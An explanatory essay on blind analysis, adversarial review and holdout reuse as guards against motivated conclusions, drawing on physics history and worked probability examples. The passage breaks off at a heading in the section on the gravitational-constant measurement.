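# Blind analysis and adversarial review as guards against motivated conclusions

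## How a preferred answer gets into honest work

Blind analysis and adversarial review are procedures for keeping the wishes of investigators, or of the people who pay them, out of their conclusions. In a blind analysis, investigators decide how to treat their data before they can see the result. In an adversarial review, other people try to find flaws in a conclusion. Most experience with these methods comes from physics, medicine and psychology, but the problem arises wherever an organisation judges its own work, as AI companies do when they assess whether a new model is safe enough to release.

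An early case in physics dates from the 1930s, when Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, written e/m. Physicists disagreed about the value. Experiments that deflected electrons in a field gave one answer and the study of spectra gave another, and Campbell (1931) considered it an open question whether the difference was real. In Dunnington's apparatus e/m was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist for an angle close to 340 degrees but not exactly that, as Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, tell the story, and without the true angle he could not finish the calculation. He measured it accurately only when the analysis was complete and he was ready to publish, according to Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*. (Roodman cites a later memoir by the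 physicist Luis Alvarez beside Dunnington's own paper, so the detail about the machinist may come from the memoir.)

Kinsler (1934) lists Dunnington's result as 1.7571 and a competing one as 1.7585, in the units of the time. The two differ by less than a tenth of one per cent, which corresponds to about a quarter of a degree in an angle of 340 degrees. An error of just one degree would therefore have been enough to hide which value the data favoured.

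Dunnington ended his paper by warning that "it is easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value." He wrote that an experimenter cannot change nature but can look for the corrections that shift a result in the desired direction.

### Terms

A motivated conclusion is one that someone reaches, without intending to deceive, partly because they or whoever pays them wanted it. It usually comes from asymmetric scrutiny, which means checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Even if every correction Dunnington could have made to his apparatus had been sound, a physicist who looked only for corrections that raise e/m would end up with a value that is too high.

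Asymmetric scrutiny can let a preferred answer into honest work because of analytic freedom, the defensible choices open to an analyst, such as which data to drop, which correction to apply and when to stop. *Many hands make tight work* (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2015) describes how 29 research teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a card, but estimates ranged from a slight tendency the other way to a very strong effect. The teams had started with varied opinions, so bias isn't needed to explain the spread. But an analyst who wanted an answer anywhere in that range could have found a respectable method that gave it.

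Fraud differs from all this in intent, though the border is blurred. Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge with oil drops, wrote that his paper covered every drop from 60 consecutive days, but his notebook shows that he left some out. In *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Jeng recounts that Millikan dropped some because the equipment was plainly malfunctioning, some because they failed consistency checks, and a few only because the charge was too far from the value he believed in. Jeng thinks the last group appears to cross into fraud, but adds that the reasons for discarding data form a continuum.

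Random errors fall in both directions and tend to cancel. In 1978 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 studies, with about 140,000 observations, in which human observers' records could be compared with those of mechanical devices. By Jeng's account, about two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, whereas unbiased observers would have produced half. Errors like these do not cancel, and more data will not remove them. A badly calibrated instrument also pushes every repetition the same way, but a physicist can usually estimate by how much and include that in the stated uncertainty. Klein and Roodman argue that nobody can make such an estimate for the experimenter's own preference.

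### Where the bias enters

A preferred answer can enter an analysis when researchers choose the selection rules while watching the result. Physicists call these rules cuts and use them to discard events that look irrelevant. Often a wide range of cuts would serve equally well but give slightly different results, so a person who can see the result may settle on a favourable cut without making a bad one. In *Blind Analyses*, a physics lecture, Oser (2010) simulated a student who searches for a new particle and adjusts ten cuts, each within the narrow band that theory allows. In 1,000 artificial data sets that contained no particle, this tuning raised the chance of a three-standard-deviation signal from 0.2% to 4.5%.

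In the 1960s, a team reported with very high statistical significance that the mass peak of a particle called the A2 was split in two, and theorists tried to explain why. Oser says one of the team's cuts threw out whole runs in which the split did not appear. The detector was so complex that there was always some reason to reject a run.

Bias also enters when people look for mistakes only after a result looks wrong. In an ordinary case Oser describes, an analyst gets a strange number, spends a couple of days checking, and fixes a bug in the code, and the number then agrees with the prediction. If the first number had agreed, the bug might never have been found. An error of this sort went unnoticed for five years in a paper on voting by the statistician Andrew Gelman. He had the sign of one variable wrong, and an undergraduate, Yang Yang Hu, discovered it while trying to replicate the work.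 Gelman told Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*, that the results had seemed perfectly reasonable.

In an older example from physics, Nichols and Hull made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light, and their result agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. A later reanalysis found a wrong constant, some logarithms taken to the wrong base and several unit errors. Once these were corrected, the result differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked their arithmetic more carefully if the errors had moved the result away from the theory, which is plausible but impossible to check.

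Nuzzo cites a 2004 study that followed discussions in three molecular-biology laboratories across 165 experiments. When results did not fit expectations, the scientists blamed the way the experiment had run 88% of the time. They may often have been right, since experiments do go wrong. But they gave little or no scrutiny to results that did fit, which is worrying because those experiments may have run no better.

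The last way a preferred answer gets in is that researchers stop when the result looks right. Neither collecting data nor checking an analysis has a natural end, and Klein and Roodman consider stopping this way probably the most common bias in their field. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas magnetised an iron cylinder and measured how it twisted, to find a number now called the g-factor. Their theory predicted 1, they reported 1.02 ± 0.10, and the correct value is about 2. Oser says they knew about the stray magnetic fields and alignment problems but thought they had them under control once the answer agreed with theory. The historian Peter Galison has speculated that they corrected the errors that pushed the number up but not those that pushed it down. Psychologists do something similar. Nuzzo reports a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in the United States, in which 58% had looked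 at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

### The procedures

Blind analysis means settling the method while the result stays hidden or scrambled. Psychologists also call it analysis blinding, and revealing the true result is called unblinding. Physicists may, for example, add a secret number to the result or close off regions of the data. Harrison argues in *Blind Analysis* that the value of a measurement carries no information about whether it is correct, so the analyst does not need it. That goes slightly too far, because an absurd value is sometimes the first sign of a forgotten correction. Oser recommends listing every check one would make after an absurd answer and doing them all before unblinding. Hiding the result guards against all the routes above, because the analyst cannot judge whether a number looks right until the choices are made, but it does not guard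 against fraud or a faulty instrument.

Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data. The analyst still sees the result, but readers can compare the analysis with the plan. In a stricter form, the registered report, journal referees judge the plan before the experiment takes place, and the journal promises to publish whatever the result. This also prevents referees from favouring results they like. A plan that fixes exclusions and sample size in advance leaves little room for tuning or early stopping, but it offers less protection against a coding error that happens to give the expected answer.

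In adversarial review, people examine a conclusion to find what is wrong with it. The reviewers may be a red team, which is a group appointed to attack a plan or system, or scientific rivals who design a study together, which is called an adversarial collaboration. They can have biases of their own. Nuzzo reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued for working with rivals on the grounds that each side quickly spots the other's lapses and their biases cancel out. This depends on the reviewers having opposing biases and seeing enough of the work to find its faults.

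Independent replication means that people who had no part in a measurement or analysis repeat it. It caught Gelman's error. It can also fail without anyone noticing, if the second group stops checking once it gets the same answer as the first. The American physicist Barnett, working independently of Einstein and de Haas at about the same time, measured the g-factor twice and got 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard of their result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

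### Who must not know what

Robert MacCoun, a psychologist and law professor at Stanford, told Stanford News that researchers who seem to recognize the term "blind analysis" are usually thinking of double-blind medical trials. Those trials hide treatment assignments from patients and clinicians, while blind analysis hides the true results from the people analyzing the data until they have settled on their methods.

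A blinded patient does not know whether the pill is the drug or a placebo, so hope cannot change what the patient feels or reports. A blinded outcome assessor, who might be the treating physician or someone reading scans, does not know which patients received the drug and so cannot favor either group in ambiguous cases. Neither precaution restrains the analyst. Even after a flawless double-blind trial, a statistician who can see which group did better still has to decide on exclusions and corrections. A blinded analyst makes those decisions without knowing which group is which, or works with numbers that a computer has shifted. In physics, the analyst is often the only person worth blinding, because there are no patients whose expectations could affect the data.

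A hired expert is a harder case, because the expert knows what the client wants before starting work. MacCoun suggests that expert witnesses could apply their preferred methods to blinded data. They would still know who was paying, but not which method would help the client. Alternatively, the expert could give an opinion without knowing which side asked for it.

### Good intentions and disclosure

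Brian Nosek, a psychologist who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nuzzo that he is not trying to produce misleading results but does have a stake in the outcome. Resolving to be fair does not help much in that position, because analysts who review their own work will find a decent reason for each choice they made. The bias comes largely from the checks they never thought to run.

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, a critique that circulated on a physics mailing list, objects that blinding makes it harder to study errors that come to light only during the measurement, that even double-blind methods fail against really determined experimenters, and that experimental physics is a matter of character. The point about determined experimenters is fair. But although Gelman showed character by publishing a correction immediately, his character had not helped him find the error.

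Disclosure of interests has a different weakness. Readers learn that a judge had something to gain, but not which checks the judge skipped or how far the answer moved, so they can distrust the result but not correct it. Disclosure also doesn't change which numbers the analyst sees. And many preferences would never appear on a disclosure form. Einstein and de Haas, for example, did not need to be paid to find agreement with theory convincing. Another common remedy is to publish the full data set, but Oser objects that the people who recheck the work may share the expectation that biased it.

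### The case for wider use

MacCoun and Perlmutter argued in *Nature* in 2015 that researchers well beyond physics should adopt blind analysis. Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel laureate in physics, had used it in his own supernova research. MacCoun told Stanford News that particle physicists and cosmologists happened to notice the problem of bias and decided to do something about it, though they are not especially prone to it. He thought the method particularly valuable for politicised topics and for questions that arise in lawsuits. He and Perlmutter did not ask for blinding to be mandatory, but suggested that researchers who prefer not to blind would ideally say so in their reports. Those who do blind could continue their analysis after unblinding, provided they label the later work as less credible.

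Medical researchers had objected that a blinded team might fail to notice that a treatment was harming patients. MacCoun's answer is a separate monitoring team that can see everything. A more serious worry, which Klein and Roodman acknowledge, is that blinding might cause researchers to miss discoveries. They quote a physicist who was looking for a rare particle decay and concentrated on suppressing background because an earlier experiment had put the decay rate below about one in a million. The real rate was around one in ten thousand, and the signal "could have been seen on the first day". Klein and Roodman recommend hiding as little as possible, and note that freely exploring a subsample would have revealed a signal of that size. Resistance is stronger in psychology. MacCoun (2017) acknowledges that many psychologists think the crisis over unreliable findings is overstated or that the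 proposed remedies might do more harm than the problem itself, and that some see missed effects as the bigger problem.

The historical cases show errors in the direction researchers wanted, but they cannot settle whether hiding the answer or adding an opponent changes what people conclude. Nobody knows what Nichols and Hull would have published if they had worked without seeing how close they were to Maxwell's prediction. Answering the question takes a comparison between people who could see the answer and people who could not, or between conclusions that faced an opponent and conclusions that did not. MacCoun and Perlmutter wanted researchers to treat the efficacy of blinding and preregistration as an empirical matter, and proposed extra grants to pay for the tests.

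## What hiding the answer changes, worked out with numbers

How far a preference can shift a result depends on how often people redo their work and what they can see when they decide to redo it. As an invented example, suppose a company ("the employer") tests a product for some danger and hopes the result will be "safe". A score above a fixed line means "dangerous". The true score is 0.5 above the line, so the product is dangerous, but each reading has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1.

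A single reading gives a wrong "safe" when its error is below −0.5, which happens 30.85% of the time.

### Redoing the unwelcome readings

Now let the employer redo every "dangerous" reading once and report the second one. Every reading is a proper test, and nobody makes up a number. A wrong "safe" can come from a first reading below the line, with probability 0.3085, or from a first reading above it followed by a second one below:

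0.3085 + 0.6915 × 0.3085 = 0.52

Allowing one redo raises the error rate from 31% to 52%. If the employer allows up to two, the product can also pass on a low third reading, which adds 0.6915 × 0.6915 × 0.3085, or about 0.15, and brings the error rate to 67%. With up to five redos, it reaches 89%. Allowing one redo also lowers the average reported score from 0.5 above the line to 0.15 above it.

Redoing a reading adds the most error when the true score is near the line. If the true score were 2 above it, a single reading would be wrong 2.3% of the time, and one redo would raise that to 4.5%, nearly double but still rare.

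Keeping the first reading helps only partly. An employer who redoes each unwelcome reading and reports the average of the two is wrong 38% of the time, compared with 24% for one who always averages two readings.

The second employer does better because the decision to take another reading has nothing to do with the result. Suppose a coin or a timetable triggers a redo with some probability q, regardless of the first reading. The chance of a wrong "safe" is then

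(1 − q) × 0.3085 + q × 0.3085 = 0.3085

for any q. Even if the second reading replaces the first every time, the rate stays at 31%.

Drug manufacturers call this problem "testing into compliance". *FDA's new guidance for industry* (Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, 2007) uses the phrase in connection with a 1993 American court case, *U.S. v. Barr Laboratories*. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals, the decision requires companies to investigate any result outside the specified limits before they retest. That helps, but companies still investigate only the failing results. If investigators find an excuse to discard one in five valid failing results, the error rate in the example is 35%.

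### The secret number

A hidden offset makes the decision to redo almost independent of the result without asking anyone to follow a timetable. The computer draws a secret number once, adds it to every result, and displays only the sum:

shown value = true result + secret number

Here "true result" means the number the analysis really gives, errors included. At unblinding, the analyst subtracts the secret number. Harrison has the program display the stated uncertainty unaltered, so the analyst can still see how precise the measurement is. Because the secret number stays fixed, the analyst can also see how much a change to the analysis moves the result.

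An employer who wants to redo unwelcome readings now has only the shown value to go by. A shown value of 4 could be a reading of 1 plus a secret 3, or a reading of −1 plus a secret 5. If the secret number could come from anywhere in a wide range, these are about equally plausible, and the employer can learn almost nothing from the shown value about which side of the line the reading fell on. The decision to redo a reading can therefore hardly depend on the result.

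The necessary width of the range can also be calculated. Suppose the employer still redoes every reading whose shown value is above the line. If the secret number comes from a normal distribution three times as wide as the measurement error, the wrong "safe" rate is 35%, and at ten times as wide it is 32%. Harrison recommends a width of a few times the experimental error. In KTeV, an experiment on the decay of particles called kaons, the spread of the secret number was at least thirty times the target precision, by Klein and Roodman's figures. In this example, a spread that wide would leave the wrong "safe" rate less than half a percentage point above 31%.

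However, a plain offset hides where a result lies but not which of two results is lower, because both have the same number added. An employer who takes two readings and keeps the lower shown value is wrong whenever either reading falls below the line, which is again 52% of the time. KTeV also had the computer choose, at random and in secret, whether to flip the sign of the result before adding the offset. The lower shown value is then the lower true reading half the time and the higher one the other half. Keeping the lower reading gives a wrong "safe" in 52% of cases and keeping the higher one does so in 10%, so the employer is wrong in 31% of cases on average.

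A hidden offset still lets the analyst see whether a correction raised or lowered the result. That is little help to someone hoping to match an accepted value, because the offset hides whether that value lies above or below the result. But an analyst who wants a low result can still choose the corrections that lower it.

The protection ends at unblinding. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) takes the strict view that a procedure is fully blind only if the team agrees beforehand to accept the unblinded result without changing any step. Klein and Roodman allow later corrections if the publication describes them. The arithmetic supports the strict view, since an employer who may redo an unwelcome result once after unblinding is back at 52%. But the strict view would also require a team to keep a result it knows is wrong. If the team discloses the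 correction, readers can at least see which of the two results it obtained blind.

### Stopping at the accepted value

In many measurements nobody hopes for a high or a low number, but teams may still stop checking once their result agrees with an accepted value, much as Einstein and de Haas stopped when theirs agreed with theory. In the model, a redo can stand in for a round of bug-hunting. Let many teams measure the same quantity, each with an error of standard deviation 1, and suppose for now that the accepted value is correct. Honest results fall within one standard deviation of it 68% of the time. If every team that lands further out redoes its work once and reports the second result, the share within one standard deviation becomes

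0.68 + 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.90

The teams still quote an error of 1, because their instruments haven't changed, but the real spread of their published results is 0.72. If they redo the work until it agrees, the spread is 0.54.

Physicists can look for this with a statistic called chi-squared. To calculate it, they divide each result's distance from the average by its stated error, square it, and add up the squares. For 14 honest measurements, the total should be about 13. If each team with an outlying result redoes its measurement once, the total falls to about 6.7. If those teams keep redoing their measurements until the results agree, it falls to 3.8. Roodman quotes 4.5 for one real set of particle lifetimes, where the expected chi-squared was also about 13. A low chi-squared doesn't show which team stopped early, because each result looks fine on its own.

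The same habit also pulls results towards an accepted value that is wrong. If the truth is one standard deviation above the accepted value, teams that redo a disagreeing result once publish, on average, a value 0.66 standard deviations above the accepted one, and teams that keep redoing it until it agrees publish one 0.28 above. Their results will be close to one another, and outsiders could easily take that agreement as confirmation. When the next generation adopts the new average as its accepted value, the field moves a little closer to the truth, but getting there can take several rounds. Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* mentions particle properties whose published values changed a great deal over the years but never by more than one standard deviation at a time.

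A hidden offset works well here because a team that sees only the offset values cannot tell when its result matches the expected one, so it must use some other reason to decide when to stop.

### Adding an opponent

Return to the dangerous product and the employer who redoes unwelcome readings once. Suppose an opponent now redoes every "safe" verdict once, and the opponent's reading stands. A wrong "safe" has to get past the employer's procedure and then past a fresh reading:

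0.52 × 0.3085 = 0.16

The rate of wrong "safe" verdicts falls from 52% to 16%, about half the 31% that a single unsteered reading gives. The employer also gains much less from repeated redos. However many the employer allows, one reading that the employer did not choose must still confirm the verdict, so the rate can never exceed 31%.

The drawback is more false alarms when the product is safe. Suppose the true score is 0.5 below the line. The employer's procedure raises a false alarm only if both readings come out high, which happens 9.5% of the time. The opponent then retests the other 90.5% and gets a "dangerous" reading in 30.85% of those cases. The total false alarm rate is 37%, compared with 31% for a single reading.

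| Procedure | Wrong "safe" (true score 0.5 above the line) | False alarm (true score 0.5 below the line) |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 31% | 31% |
| Employer redoes "dangerous" once | 52% | 10% |
| Opponent redoes "safe" once | 10% | 52% |
| Employer redoes, then opponent | 16% | 37% |
| Two readings, always averaged | 24% | 24% |

The employer's redo trades false alarms for missed dangers without making the test worse overall, since the two rates add up to 62% with or without it. An opponent trades them back, which offsets the employer's influence but does not make the test neutral. Someone who fears a missed danger far more than a false alarm may still want an opponent. But the balance depends on details unrelated to the product, such as who goes last. If the employer may redo once more after the opponent, the wrong "safe" rate rises from 16% to 42%.

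Averaging two readings under a fixed rule gives a better total (48%) than the employer and opponent together (53%), and it needs slightly fewer readings. The two adversaries waste information because each discards a reading they dislike.

### Errors that every reading shares

So far the errors have been random. If the apparatus also reads 1 too low every time, the dangerous product, truly 0.5 above the line, looks as if it were 0.5 below. A single completely blind reading then gives a wrong "safe" 69% of the time. Averaging 25 blind readings reduces the random error to a fifth of its size but raises the rate of wrong answers to 99%, because the average settles on the wrong value. Even when the employer is followed by the opponent, with both using the same apparatus, they get it wrong 63% of the time.

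Subtracting the secret number at the end leaves the fault in the result. Testing an object whose score is already known could reveal that the apparatus reads 1 too low, and adding 1 to every score would correct it. A second apparatus with different faults could also expose the error.

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* includes the objection that blinding gets in the way of the search for systematic errors, which are errors that every reading shares. The objection rests partly on KTeV, which had to remove its secret sign flip early to evaluate these errors. That is a fair objection to the sign flip, but KTeV kept the offset until a week before it announced the result. It lost protection against an analyst who favours one direction, but it still couldn't see how close its result was to earlier measurements.

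### Limiting what each look reveals

Analysts often can't get fresh readings, and may have many ideas to try on one fixed dataset. The usual precaution is to set part of the data aside as a holdout, develop a model on the rest (the training set), and check it against the holdout at the end. This form of blinding works as long as the analyst checks the holdout only once, but most people change the model and check again after a disappointing result.

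In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who used the holdout data to help choose variables. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label assigned by chance, so no method could predict the label more than 50% of the time. The analyst kept only variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a predictor from the 500 most strongly correlated with the label in the training set. The predictor scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but did no better than chance on new data.

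They also give a counting argument for why looking at the holdout raises the risk of error so much. If everything the analyst has learned from the holdout fits into k binary digits, the analyst can do at most 2^k different things next. The chance of being misled is then at most 2^k times what it would be for an analysis fixed in advance. The employer with one redo learned a single binary digit, "welcome" or "unwelcome", so the rate of wrong "safe" conclusions could be at most twice 31%, or 62%, and was actually 52%. A blinded employer learns nothing, so the rate stays at 31%.

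Their reusable holdout algorithm, Thresholdout, lets the analyst ask many questions while revealing very little about the held-out data. The analyst can ask for any quantity that can be averaged over the records, such as the share of labels a model predicts correctly. Before the first question, someone sets a tolerance, an amount of noise and a budget. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. It adds a random amount to the tolerance, so that the analyst does not know exactly where the limit lies.
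2. For each question, it checks the budget. If nothing is left, it refuses to answer.
3. Otherwise it calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout, and compares the gap between them with the tolerance plus a fresh random amount.
4. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average. The analyst could have calculated that already, and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
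5. If the gap is larger, the analyst has probably fitted a quirk of the training set. The algorithm returns the holdout average with noise added, takes one unit from the budget, and draws a new random amount for the tolerance.

The noise limits the influence of any single holdout record on an answer, so the analyst cannot gradually learn the holdout's quirks and tune a model to them. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was correct to within the tolerance of 0.04. In a second simulation, where 20 of the variables carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good predictor.

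Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true average until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number that expose overfitting, and so use up the budget, must grow more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats that limit as a weakness and proposes an alternative that answers only yes or no. The earlier *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by the same six researchers as the 2015 paper, tackled the harder problem of answering every question from the protected data. Its main algorithm takes exponential time, which other researchers showed is unavoidable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Thresholdout is faster because it answers from the holdout only when it detects overfitting.

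Taken literally, the guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose an analyst wants 100 answers, each within 0.1 of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10. The theorem then requires a holdout of about 14 million records. For 100 questions written down in advance, a standard bound requires a little over 400 records. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulations than the proof requires, and they write that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Their simulations suggest that the method works with far less data, but the theorem does not guarantee this at those settings.

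## How physicists and cosmologists hide their results from themselves

A physicist who wants to work blind first has to decide what to hide. Klein and Roodman list four options: the events that would make up a signal, the numerical answer, the number of events in the data, and some fraction of the data. The right choice depends on the measurement. A search for something very rare may come down to one or two events, which a team can hide while it works on the rest. A precise measurement of a constant draws on all the data, so the analysts have to see everything except the final number.

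### Closed boxes

Modern blind analysis began around 1990 with E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The team searched for decays of the long-lived neutral kaon, an unstable particle, into just a muon and an electron. Standard theory gave no reason to expect such decays, and the experiment was sensitive enough to detect them at a rate of about one in a hundred billion.

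For each muon and electron that appeared together, the team calculated the mass their parent particle must have had and how much momentum the pair carried sideways to the kaon's path. A real decay of this kind would give the kaon's mass and almost no sideways momentum. On a plot of the two quantities, real decays would fall inside a small rectangle, while most of the background, such as decays in which an unseen neutrino carries off some energy, would fall outside it. The team kept this rectangle, the hidden signal box, closed while it chose its cuts and estimated the background expected inside it.

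With so few events, a single decision can create or destroy a discovery. Klein and Roodman remark that nearly every event looks unusual if examined closely enough, so an analyst can find a reason to discard or keep it. E791's physicists could easily have missed a real decay if they had adjusted the cuts around events that looked suspiciously close to the edge of the box. For the same reason, Roodman notes, teams usually hide the events in a box somewhat larger than the final signal region, so they can also choose the exact boundary blind.

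Bias can also affect larger samples, as Oser's simulated student showed. In Klein and Roodman's example, a search starts with 2,500 events and applies ten cuts. If each cut keeps just 1% more events in the signal region than an unbiased cut would, together they create an apparent signal of about three standard deviations. Klein and Roodman admit that this much bias takes some work to produce, unless the data already contain a lucky fluctuation.

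A team can use a closed box only if it knows where the signal would be. In 2003, Roodman counted searches for new particles of unknown mass among the hard cases, because there is no one place to put the box, and thought they were perhaps also the most vulnerable to bias. By 2012, this difficulty had been partly removed for the Higgs boson search at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Earlier searches had ruled out most possible masses, and in December 2011 both of the large experiments there, ATLAS and CMS, had reported a modest excess near 125 GeV, the unit in which physicists give particle masses. But every analyst now also knew which new events to hope for. CMS therefore settled its selection rules for the 2012 data before looking at the region where the Higgs might be. It looked there only in June, a few weeks before the two experiments announced the discovery on 4 July.

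### Offsets and pictures

KTeV, the kaon experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, measured ε′/ε, a number that describes a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the way kaons decay into pairs of pions. Physicists expected it to be between 0.0001 and 0.001. The team obtained it by fitting a model to all its data, so there were no particular events to hide. The fitting program disguised the answer with a secret offset and a possible sign flip. When the physicists removed the offset in 1999, they got 0.0028. An earlier Fermilab experiment, E731, had found 0.0007, which was compatible with zero, while a rival group at CERN had found 0.0023. The blind result was closer to the rival group's than to E731's, which some of KTeV's physicists had helped produce.

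A graph can reveal a result even when the number is hidden. BABAR, an experiment in California, compared the decays of particles called B mesons with those of their antimatter counterparts. A plot of the decay times for the two kinds showed the size and sign of the difference. Roodman describes how the team flipped one of the two distributions and shifted both by a secret amount before anyone plotted them. The team also banned plots with the fitted curve drawn through the data, because the curve would have shown the difference too. Analysts could see only the gaps between curve and data. By the second round of the measurement, the physicists had realised that they could plot both kinds of decay added together, which hid the difference without flipping or shifting anything.

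BABAR's members had reservations about blinding at first, but it became their standard method, partly because it fitted into the way a large collaboration reviews its own work. Analysts presented a result while it was still blind and made changes in response to colleagues' criticism. They unblinded it only when a wider group or an internal review committee was satisfied. Klein and Roodman recommend that the analysts not make the decision to unblind themselves, since this makes the internal review more effective. Reviewers who haven't seen the answer can't let a liking for it soften their criticism.

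### A clock that runs wrong

The Muon g-2 team, also at Fermilab, built its blinding into the hardware. Muons are heavier relatives of the electron, and each behaves like a small spinning magnet. They circled inside a large magnetic ring, where their spin slowly drifted away from their direction of travel. The team measured the frequency of this drift by timing the particles that the muons decayed into, then combined it with the strength of the magnetic field to calculate how far the muon's magnetism departs from the simplest theory.

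A clock with a nominal frequency of 40 megahertz timed the decays. Two Fermilab physicists from outside the collaboration set it slightly wrong, by up to 25 parts per million, and kept the true frequency secret. Every time interval the experiment recorded was off by the same fraction, and so was the frequency the analysts extracted. An older measurement had disagreed with the theoretical prediction by about 2.4 parts per million. The possible error in the clock was about ten times as large, so nobody on the team could tell whether the new data favoured the older measurement or the theory.

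Several groups within the collaboration analysed the same data and could have drifted towards one another's answers, so each group added its own software offset. The groups later removed these offsets to see whether they agreed, while the clock's true frequency remained secret. This let them check their agreement without learning the answer, which a single secret would not have allowed.

In February 2021 the collaboration met by video and voted to unblind its first set of data. The result agreed with the older measurement. The team published a second result in 2023 and its final value, 0.001165920705 with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, in June 2025. All three Fermilab results agree. The team analysed the later data with the answer hidden too, which made it much harder to steer those results unintentionally towards the first one.

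### Planted signals

By 2010, gravitational-wave detectors had never found a real signal, and a team that had seen only noise for years might dismiss the first real event or accept a false one too eagerly. The collaboration that runs LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, therefore allowed a few members to add fake signals by moving the detectors' mirrors. Everyone else knew only that this might happen.

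On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded what looked like the merger of two very dense objects. The signal seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. The collaboration analysed it for six months, estimated that noise would imitate such an event about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper. At a meeting in Arcadia, California, in March 2011, the leaders opened an envelope and revealed that the signal was a fake.

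The exercise tested the whole chain from detection to the draft of a discovery paper, which no hidden offset could do. It also took a great deal of work, and a planted signal can test only for the kind of event someone thought to plant. Because signals could be planted, physicists also had to rule out an injection before they could believe a strong signal that arrived in September 2015. The signal was real and became the first detection of gravitational waves.

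Physicists searching for dark matter use the same idea on a smaller scale and call it salting. In LUX and its successor, LUX-ZEPLIN, they monitored tanks of liquid xenon deep underground in South Dakota for the faint flashes that a dark-matter particle might cause. The teams mixed fake events into the data without telling the analysts which events were fake. The LUX-ZEPLIN team salted the data behind the results it announced in August 2024, which showed no sign of dark matter.

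Salting the data with fake events guards against bias in both directions. An analyst who hopes for a discovery can't trust an exciting event, because it may be fake. One who would rather report a clean detector and a strong limit may be tempted to invent a cut that removes awkward events, but the cut may also remove fake ones, and this will be discovered when the fakes are revealed at the end. Unlike a closed box, salting lets analysts look at every event. Klein and Roodman doubted that any blind technique could work where people judge events one by one. Salting comes closest to working there, provided experienced people can't pick out the fakes.

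### The gravitational constant

Large collaborations can spread a secret across committees and computers, but Stephan Schlamminger, a physicist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Maryland, led a much smaller team and used an envelope to keep the secret.

He was measuring the gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of the attraction between any two masses. Physicists have tried to measure it precisely since Henry Cavendish's experiment of 1798, and the modern results do not agree. Rothleitner and Schlamminger (2025), in *Activities of Working Group 13 "Newtonian Constant of Gravitation, G"*, put their spread at around 100 parts per million, although the claimed accuracy of the best experiments is about 12 parts per million. The internationally recommended value is 6.67430 (this and the values below are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). CODATA, the committee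 responsible for that value, multiplied the experimenters' stated uncertainties by 3.9 when calculating it.

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, had one of the highest values of G. Both versions of its apparatus gave results well above other laboratories', and the second gave 6.67554. In 2016 BIPM shipped that second apparatus to NIST, where Schlamminger's team set out to repeat the measurement. The abstract of a talk he planned for 2022, *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance*, called the work "independent" and "blind". Because he already knew the French result, Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer his own towards it. Hunt, in *A new experiment deepens the mystery over gravitational constant, Big G*, adds that he also wanted to keep himself from stopping too soon.

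The apparatus is a torsion balance. Four copper cylinders of about 1.2 kilograms each rest on a disk that hangs from a thin metal ribbon, and four heavier ones of roughly 11 kilograms stand around them on a carousel. The heavy cylinders attract the light ones, which turns the disk. In the free mode, the physicists measure how far it turns. In the servo mode, they apply a voltage that stops it from turning and calculate the force from that voltage. The NIST team also repeated the experiment with heavy cylinders made of sapphire. The team replaced the disk and rewrote the control software too, according to Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*.

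Calculating G from the force requires knowing the masses. Schlamminger's colleague Patrick Abbott subtracted a secret number from some of the recorded masses before passing them on. If a recorded mass is too low, the calculated G comes out too high by the same fraction. For an 11-kilogram cylinder, an error of less than three grams would shift G by as much as the whole gap between the French result and the one that NIST eventually published. The team could still see everything else about the experiment, including the distances, angles and voltages.

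Accounts differ on which masses Abbott altered. NIST mentions some of them, while Schlamminger said, in *One of the great unresolved embarrassments of physics*, that the bias applied to all the masses the group weighed for him. This matters because a fractional error in the copper weights alone would have made the copper and sapphire results differ when they should agree, and the team might have guessed the hidden error from the difference.

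#### The envelope stays closed

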